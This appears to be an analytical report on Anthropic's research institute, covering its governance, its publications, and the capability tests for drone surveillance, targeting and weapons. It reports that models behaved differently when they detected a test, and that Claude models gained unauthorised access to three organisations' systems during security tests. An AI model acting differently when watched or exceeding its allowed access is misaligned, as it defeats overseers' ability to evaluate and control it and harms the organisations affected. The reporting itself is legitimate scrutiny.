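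| Washington influence | Studies that appear in time for bills and hearings and support positions Heck's team already holds | Findings that undercut one of those positions, for example on export controls |
| Urgent public-interest research | Prompt release of information that embarrasses Anthropic or helps its rivals | Broken promises on data, or bad news that outsiders reveal first |
| Customers' trust | A concentration on reliability, security and business use, with quick disclosure of faults Anthropic can fix | Expensive work of no interest to customers, or warnings that discourage sales |

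Anthropic made its own account easier to check in May. It promised to publish more detailed Economic Index data more often, and to share more about how much AI tools had sped up its own work. It also wrote that the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", perhaps by getting the company to share data it would otherwise keep private or to release its technology differently.

Most of the explanations can be true together. Clark holds two of them, since he believes the research is both urgent and good for business. Heck's team can benefit from honest research without influencing it. The legitimacy explanation mainly concerns the launch, so it could be right about March 2026 and irrelevant to the institute's work a year later. But the claim that the institute reports candidly conflicts with any claim that it publishes only what helps the company's lobbying or sales.

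Ordinary studies will rarely show which explanation is right. A report showing that businesses save time with Claude would inform the public, please customers and give Heck's team something to take to Congress. The proposed motives would lead to different decisions only when a finding would harm Anthropic's interests. Those cases are the hardest to observe, because outsiders may never learn that an unpublished study existed.

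### Who controls the findings

Manufacturers who research the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest that can bias the results. *10A.3 Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley, 2019) makes this point about the tobacco industry. Anthropic has the same conflict, and it also controls the data, the computing power and the decision to publish.

In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that a handful of AI developers hold most of the information on how people use AI. Outsiders can read the developers' analyses, which often address the developers' own questions, or use public datasets, which are skewed towards casual use.

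Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results independently. This is an improvement, because an outsider may ask a question that nobody at the company wants to ask. But the groups still had to rely on Anthropic to collect the data properly, and the company decides which researchers it works with.

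Computing power is a less obvious form of control. The institute has no reserved share and depends on the week-by-week allocation that Clark described to Field. That may suit it well in some weeks, but a long study of whether Claude can help build its successor might need a lot of computing power for months, and the researchers would have to compete for it repeatedly with products that earn money. Clark did not expect conflicts.

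He also had "no concerns" about funding, and so far events have supported him. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the company's October stock market filing that it had $131 billion on hand. An institute of a few dozen people costs very little by comparison. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to close it to save money, but it could still cut the budget if it disliked the results.

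Publishing unwelcome findings is the most serious difficulty. When Field asked about such findings, Clark mentioned his recent talk with Amodei about openness and said the co-founders had "similar values" about disclosure. He added that a public benefit corporation can pursue aims "not solely for fiduciary gain". He may well have been sincere, but his answer depends on the founders keeping those values, and he mentioned no rule that would protect a researcher if they changed their minds.

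Gadinis gives a reason to want such a rule, arguing that companies facing a failure often hide it. He cites scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew long before anyone outside. Those cases were extreme, but withholding an awkward study of job losses would be easier because it would usually be legal.

Anthropic sometimes publishes information that reflects badly on it. Gadinis notes that the company warned investors that its models had behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring did not cover every deployment, and that it might lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, so these warnings are weaker evidence of candour than a voluntary report would be. They also qualify the institute's claim to a unique view from inside, because it cannot report on what Anthropic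 itself fails to see.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. Giving outsiders similar access to the institute's unpublished work, and letting them say publicly when a study is held back, would do more for the institute's credibility than further assurances from Clark.

### Public benefit status and the Trust

Clark's appeal to public benefit status has some legal basis. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, states that Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

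In July a Delaware court confirmed in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of such companies must strike this balance, while directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on stockholders' wealth. Anthropic's board can therefore defend publishing a study that hurts sales. But it could also withhold the study, after deciding that the harm to the business outweighed the public's interest in reading it, and argue that it had done what the law required.

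Experts told Ortutay that the arrangement gives the company wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when public benefit became costly. She also worried that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not ask the right questions about public benefit. The institute could help by listening to people outside that world, as Anthropic promised at the launch, though its own researchers are part of it.

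The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold Anthropic to its purpose. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance and hold a special share that lets them choose directors. How much power this gives them is disputed. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, said the trust was opaque but could stop company decisions. Chris Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reported that the trust could appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

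Ortutay found that the trust elects three directors but only nominates a fourth, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. This fits the qualified wording of Anthropic's registration statement, which says the trust "generally" has authority over a majority of the board. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions, and that if they disagreed with the directors, they might be unable to remove a majority of them. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees sided with them.

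Clark, who heads the institute, is one of seven Anthropic co-founders who belong to a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. His part in controlling those votes probably protects the institute from investors who think it a waste of money, but not from the founders themselves. If one of the institute's findings threatened Anthropic, Clark would have a conflict of interest as both head of the institute and a co-founder.

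The trust also depends on the institute for information. In May, Anthropic wrote that it had developed the research agenda with the trust and expected the institute's work to become an important input to the trust. The trustees could be a valuable audience for the researchers because they have a reason to want bad news and some power to act on it. But they would be judging the company partly on evidence from a unit that a co-founder runs, and the founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

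So neither arrangement is an enforceable guarantee that the institute will publish what it finds. They protect directors legally when they put the public first, and let the trustees respond if the directors persistently fail to. Maroussia Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, is more pessimistic, arguing that the leading AI companies all resolve such tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. Anthropic's refusal to give up its red lines counts against her claim, since it put a great deal of revenue at risk, although a company that markets itself as trustworthy may also have expected to gain from refusing.

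Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Gadinis told Ortutay that the pressure on a listed company to answer questions might do as much for transparency as Anthropic's unusual governance. Investors will certainly ask about anything that threatens revenue. They have less reason to ask about an unpublished study if withholding it mainly hurts other people, such as workers whose jobs Claude can do.

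## What the Institute has studied and published since

On 7 May 2026, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic published a research agenda for the institute. Comparing it with the studies that followed shows how much the institute has worked on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the subjects of the Pentagon dispute.

### The agenda of 7 May

The agenda has four parts. "Economic diffusion" covers who adopts AI and how it affects growth, jobs and training. "Threats and resilience" covers the misuse of AI and how societies can defend themselves. "AI systems in the wild" covers the effects of AI on people and institutions, and the rules for AI agents that act on their own. "AI-driven R&D" is about AI that speeds up science, including the development of AI.

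Anthropic wrote the agenda with its Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff from across the company. It did not say which questions the trustees proposed or whether they objected to any, so outsiders cannot tell how much the trust influenced the agenda. Anthropic also said it would revise the questions as evidence accumulated, and offered four-month paid fellowships to people who wanted to work on them.

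The agenda has 35 headed questions, most of which contain several smaller ones. Three directly concern the red lines. Anthropic asks whether AI will make surveillance cheaper or more effective, and whether researchers can build tools to detect when AI is being used for "surveillance and repression". It also asks what happens as armed forces build AI into their command and control systems, as part of a question about whether AI favours attackers over defenders.

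Two more questions concern who gets to decide, which was also at issue in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic cites the Cold War hotline between the White House and the Kremlin, asks what an AI crisis would require, and suggests that a hotline might connect a company and a state. This resembles the phone call that Emil Michael had complained about, but the resemblance may be accidental, since the agenda is about international crises and Michael was complaining about a supplier. Anthropic also asks who should be able to slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves, and names governments and companies as candidates. This question is about control over AI's development rather than over its military use, which was the subject of the Pentagon dispute.

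The share is about 9% if three of the 35 questions count, and about 14% if five do. A broader count could include a question about companies, because it mentions employers who might "systematically surveil workers", or one about where the law requires a human to stay involved in overseeing AI. Twelve questions, about a third of the total, are about the economy.

The surveillance questions are also more general than Amodei's objections to the Pentagon's terms. In the agenda, Anthropic does not ask about warrants, purchases of personal data or any particular government, and it does not name the Pentagon, the supply chain risk designation or the lawsuits. Anthropic had a reason to be careful, because the D.C. Circuit was due to hear its case 12 days later, but it had left the dispute out of the launch post too.

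### Project Pilot and Drone-Bench

By July, Anthropic had published Project Pilot, a study on a subject close to the surveillance red line. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which builds tests for AI agents, examined whether AI models could make a small drone find and follow a particular person in an office. They chose the task because it has good uses, such as search and rescue, but could be abused by private individuals or through "overreach of a legitimate authority".

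Andon Labs divided the job into five sub-tasks: mapping the office from video, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph, and following them. It reproduced each one in software to test many models quickly, and called the benchmark Drone-Bench. To pass a sub-task, a model had to do at least as well as software that Andon's staff had written with the help of AI coding agents. The staff were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so this was a realistic standard rather than the best people could achieve.

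Andon ran the tests and Anthropic had no access to Drone-Bench, which reduced the risk that Anthropic would tune its models to do well on it. In *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, Andon called the benchmark "independent but based on Project Pilot", but it was not fully independent because Andon had consulted Anthropic when creating it.

Andon tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to models released in 2026. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. In ten simulated runs, it matched the human standard at least once on every sub-task except mapping, where the best result was about 47% of the standard. Its average performance reached the standard on only three of the five sub-tasks.

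Fable 5 then flew a real drone. It recognised and followed the person noticeably better than Andon's software, but it could not get from room to room because of errors in its map. In one flight it steered the drone towards a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

The drones flew slowly, in a single office with few people, and Andon did not test them outdoors or in crowds. Anthropic therefore treated the results as a sign of where AI was heading, not as proof that a model could carry out real surveillance. It expected a model able to map the office would soon manage the whole task. That forecast held up well. In September, Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass the benchmark.

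The study is relevant to the Pentagon dispute mainly because of what Anthropic wrote about human oversight. While a model is unreliable, keeping a person involved saves money by preventing mistakes. Once the model becomes reliable, Anthropic expects "real pressure to treat human oversight as a cost rather than a safeguard". The same pressure could apply to weapons. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons weakens as models become more reliable, which is also when the temptation to remove the human grows.

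Anthropic mentioned neither the dispute nor the institute in its account of Project Pilot. The experiment was also not close to crossing either red line, because the drone carried no weapon and following one person around an office is very different from monitoring a population.

### The September tests of targeting and weapons

On 10 September Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which measures how well AI models can find people from scraps of information and write flight software for armed drones. The team tested four Claude models and compared them with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

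Anthropic studied the search for people because the high cost of finding them currently protects them. Much of the data needed to identify someone is already online or cheap to buy, but a trained analyst has to search it and connect the pieces. If AI can do the analyst's work, small groups could do what only intelligence agencies can do now, and the agencies could examine many more people.

For the first test, the team created 200 tasks using simulated social media posts from fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. Claude Mythos Preview did best on both. It needed about 11 minutes for a typical sample of 37,000 words, which a human analyst would take about two and a half hours just to read. But an AI model had written the posts, and they were repetitive and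 unnatural. Anthropic considered the scores useful for comparing models, but much less so for predicting how well a model would do with real people's accounts.

The team tested whether models could work out where 6,000 real social media photographs were taken, without location data or search tools. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km. In an earlier study, the best human players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a picture was taken, had a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough because the players could look around in street scenes, while the models had a much more varied set of still photographs.

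The team also had the models estimate where 1,697 anonymised Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. The posts came from a public collection dating from 2010, so the team checked whether the models had memorised the answers and found no sign of this. The best median error was about 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York City. At least one model placed 135 of the users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic attributed 23 of those successes mostly to luck. In most of the other cases, the user had named a street, a venue or a campus building in their posts. The models regularly tried to identify the users as a step towards locating them.

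In the weapons tests, the models wrote and improved software for a simulated small drone. The drone had to reach a vehicle, drop a payload near a target or find its way despite interference with its satellite navigation. The main results for locating people and reaching a vehicle were as follows.

| Model | Median error, photographs | Median error, Twitter posts | Simulated drone flights that hit the vehicle |
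|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | 385 km | 26.4 km | 1.6% |

The drone results are averages across nine levels of difficulty, with 540 flights for each model. Opus 5 succeeded in 80% of flights against a parked, brightly coloured car. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it.

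Most of the models could easily drop a payload on a stationary target. When the target moved and the wind gusted, Opus 5 succeeded in 28% of flights and no other model succeeded in more than 7%. In the navigation test, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route with a clean satellite signal, but none succeeded in the hardest conditions.

The main limitation of these results is that they come from simulations. The simulated scenes were much simpler than a battlefield, and software that works in them might fail on real hardware. The team also did not compare people using AI with people working without it, so the study does not show how much the models would help an attacker, who would still need materials and equipment. But a real engineer could search the internet, test a real drone and correct the model's mistakes. Anthropic therefore thought the results were more likely to understate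 the danger than to exaggerate it.

### What the tests imply about the red lines

The drone results fit Amodei's claim that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. A weapon that works against a conspicuous parked car and fails against a camouflaged one is a poor weapon, and possibly dangerous to bystanders. But the study does not test his claim directly, because the models were writing software for a drone, and in the vehicle test the team had already marked the target for them. A fully autonomous weapon would have to choose whom to attack, which worries people most.

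The study gives stronger support to Amodei's argument that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The team found that models could quickly piece together scattered information about people. Anthropic then urged democracies to check whether their laws still work when mass surveillance no longer needs large numbers of experts, and to change those that do not. Amodei had told the Pentagon something very similar.

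Yet in the study, Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon, the red lines or the lawsuits over these two uses of its models. It concentrated on criminals, small armed groups and authoritarian states, and quoted a warning from Amodei about China's army and security ministry. It said that the US government should pass better laws, but not that the government had demanded Claude without restrictions.

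The study also recommended that democracies protect their lead in advanced chips. Anthropic was already lobbying for this, and export controls are one of the priorities of Sarah Heck's Public Policy team. The recommendation is weak evidence that the research serves the company's work in Washington, because someone who had never worked with Heck might recommend the same thing after seeing what the models could do. A critic of export controls could also cite the results, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 did about as well as Sonnet 5 at locating photographs despite the controls.

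### Whether the Frontier Red Team still belonged to the institute

The Frontier Red Team, one of the three teams merged into the institute, conducted the weapons study, but Anthropic did not mention the institute in it. In the May agenda, the company still expected many of the questions about threats to guide the team's research.

Later evidence does not establish whether the team was still part of the institute in September. The team's page describes its work on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems without mentioning the institute, whereas Anthropic links to the institute from the page of its Economics team. A team's page may omit its parent body for many reasons, so this does not show that Anthropic had moved the team.

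The answer affects how much of the dispute appears in the institute's work. If the team had left by the summer, the September study would be Anthropic's research but not the institute's, which would remove most of the evidence that the institute took up military AI. The May questions would remain, but they are much weaker evidence than completed studies.

### Interviews, jobs and AI that builds AI

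Most of the work by the institute and its founding teams was about other subjects. On 18 March, one week after the launch, Anthropic published the results of interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about how they used AI, what they hoped it might make possible and what they feared. Anthropic called this the largest and most multilingual qualitative study of its kind.

A study of that size must have begun before the institute opened, which is further evidence that the institute inherited much of its early work. Despite their number, the 81,000 participants cannot represent the public, because they were all Claude users who accepted Anthropic's invitation to talk about it, and many people avoid AI altogether.

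The economists used data that only Anthropic had. One study examined about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, involving about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% over those seven months. The economists estimated this value by comparing the tasks with advertisements for freelance work, so the figure does not measure what users earned or saved. The finding is useful to researchers, but it could also help Anthropic sell Claude Code.

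Other economic work was less promotional. An Anthropic economist and the independent researcher David Roodman reviewed the evidence on retraining programmes for workers. The Economics team also studied what work robots could do and, in a project called Swap, what happens when AI agents trade on people's behalf.

The institute's other main subject was AI that helps develop AI. In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which used previously unreleased internal data to show that AI was already speeding up the company's work. Anthropic had promised this kind of information in May. It wrote in the paper that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but might do so before most institutions were ready.

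By September, Anthropic had also proposed regular measurements. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains how to track the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its computing power. It also gives Anthropic's own current figures. The computing power measure is interesting because the institute has no guaranteed share of that power. Regular figures might show outsiders how much Anthropic devotes to building stronger models, which a promise to take safety seriously would not reveal.

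In December, the company's Research page listed 39 posts by the Frontier Red Team, 30 by Societal Impacts and 28 by Economics. These totals include work from before the launch, so they don't show exactly what share of the output since March concerned surveillance or weapons. But Project Pilot and the September tests were clearly a small part of the work. The most recent posts on the Frontier Red Team page were about cryptography and finding software flaws, not drones.

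### Findings Anthropic might have preferred to avoid

Anthropic had promised candour, so the most informative publications are those that could have hurt the company. September's economic scenarios seem at first to be a good example. Anton Korinek, one of the institute's founding hires, and his colleagues modelled how AI might affect the US economy by 2030. Brown (2026) reported the results for Axios in *How AI might reshape the economy*.

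In the mildest scenario, AI performs 4% of the economy's tasks and has little effect on employment. In the middle one, it performs 12%, the economy is 8.3% larger than it would be without AI, and unemployment is 4.6%. In the most extreme, AI does nearly a third of all work and the economy is 32% larger, but unemployment reaches almost 12% and white-collar employment falls by more than 20%. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so workers collectively earn about as much as they would have without AI, while investors take the gains.

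A company that sells AI to employers gains little from telling their employees this. The economists also left out factors that could make matters worse, such as advances in robotics or a recession in which people who lose their jobs spend less and cause further layoffs.

But the scenarios also suited Anthropic in some ways. Amodei had often warned about job losses, so the results were consistent with the company's message. A forecast that AI might make the economy a third larger would also appeal to investors, and Anthropic filed for its stock market listing the following month. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's own presentation of the work, is more reassuring than Brown's article. It places the harm to knowledge workers in scenarios with growth "faster than anything in economic history" and treats sharing the wealth as the main problem. But it lets readers enter their own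 assumptions and see the consequences, so they need not accept Anthropic's view of which future is likely.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* is a clearer case of bad news. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The company found the incidents by reviewing its own records, but began doing so only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. It may also have had little choice about publishing, because the affected organisations could have disclosed the incidents themselves.

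On the day Judge Lin heard arguments in San Francisco, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other people's systems. The D.C. Circuit was still considering whether Claude's unpredictability made the company a supply chain risk. A company that timed its research to help its legal case would be unlikely to have chosen that day for the disclosure. This counts against the idea that Anthropic controlled its publications mainly to protect its position in the dispute, but it is only one disclosure, by the Frontier Red Team, and is little evidence about studies Anthropic might have kept to itself.

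### Effects on the company

At the launch, Anthropic said that what the institute learned would inform how the whole company acted. In May it gave Project Glasswing, its programme for using the Mythos model to strengthen cyber defences, as an example. Anthropic said that analyses of cyber threats had contributed to the project and affected how the company released its technology.

This is plausible, because the Frontier Red Team had been studying Claude's ability to find software flaws before the launch. Glasswing also led to a service that outsiders can check, which scans open-source software for vulnerabilities at the developers' request. But Anthropic did not say what it would have done without the team's analyses, so its account does not show how much those analyses changed the decision.

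The September weapons study helped explain why Anthropic needed new classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with weapons, but it was not the reason the company built them. Anthropic said it introduced them after discovering that people were misusing Claude for weapons work. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* described one case, involving drones intended to choose targets and detonate without human involvement.

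There is better evidence that the institute's questions affected what Anthropic shares. In May the institute asked how people outside AI companies could study real use of the technology. In August, Societal Impacts described its pilot with three outside research groups, and Anthropic invited other researchers to express interest in working with it. The company also planned to host independent evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams, and in October it announced that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic still selects the outsiders, but they can see information that the company previously kept internal.

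None of this shows that the institute has stopped a product or made the company give up revenue. The institute may have had more influence than outsiders can see, since internal advice often leaves no public trace. It may also have had less than Anthropic suggests, since a company can easily credit its researchers with a decision it had already made.

It is too early to judge Clark's forecast to The Verge that the institute's staff of about 30 would double every year. With steady growth at that rate, it would have roughly 50 people by early December 2026 and about 60 by March 2027. The number of publications is a poor substitute for a headcount, because the founding teams were already productive and now had much better AI tools. Any later headcount will also depend on which teams it includes. The Frontier Red Team had about 15 researchers in 2025, so counting it or leaving it out could make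 the institute appear to grow or shrink by half its original size.

### An older interest in robots

Although the drone studies overlap with the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's earlier robotics work is a reason for caution about concluding that one led to the other. Anthropic says it ran its robot dog experiment, published in November 2025, in August of that year, before the autumn talks in which the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Even earlier, the company had used simulations to test whether Claude could train a system to control a four-legged robot.

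In its account of the robot dog experiment, Anthropic explained this interest without mentioning weapons. It thought tasks people could do with AI's help would often become tasks AI could do alone, and it wanted to know when models would be able to operate unfamiliar machines. The experiment was small and lasted one day, and neither team got its robot to fetch the ball entirely by itself.

After the launch, Anthropic published a second phase of the robot dog project on 18 June. Three weeks later, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) described giving language models control of several kinds of robot, including a mechanical arm and a simulated humanoid. Project Pilot fits into this series. The team had already tested an AI shopkeeper, a robot dog and a robot arm, so it did not need the dispute with the Pentagon to think of testing a drone.

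Anthropic had also sought military drone work before the blacklisting. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, citing Bloomberg, reported that in early 2026 the company entered a $100 million contest for drones that respond to a commander's voice. Claude would have translated spoken orders into instructions and coordinated the drones, but it would not have chosen targets, and people could have shut the system down. Anthropic did not win. Its entry shows that it was willing to work on military drones as long as humans made the decisions about weapons.

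The earlier robot experiments explain the September study less well, because a robot dog has little to do with identifying protesters from their social media accounts or hitting a moving vehicle. The misuse that Anthropic found on its own platform and the use of drones in Ukraine could explain those tests without the lawsuits. The dispute could still have made the subject seem more urgent or persuaded managers to approve the work. Anthropic's research proposals could show whether it did, if they recorded when and why the team first suggested the tests.
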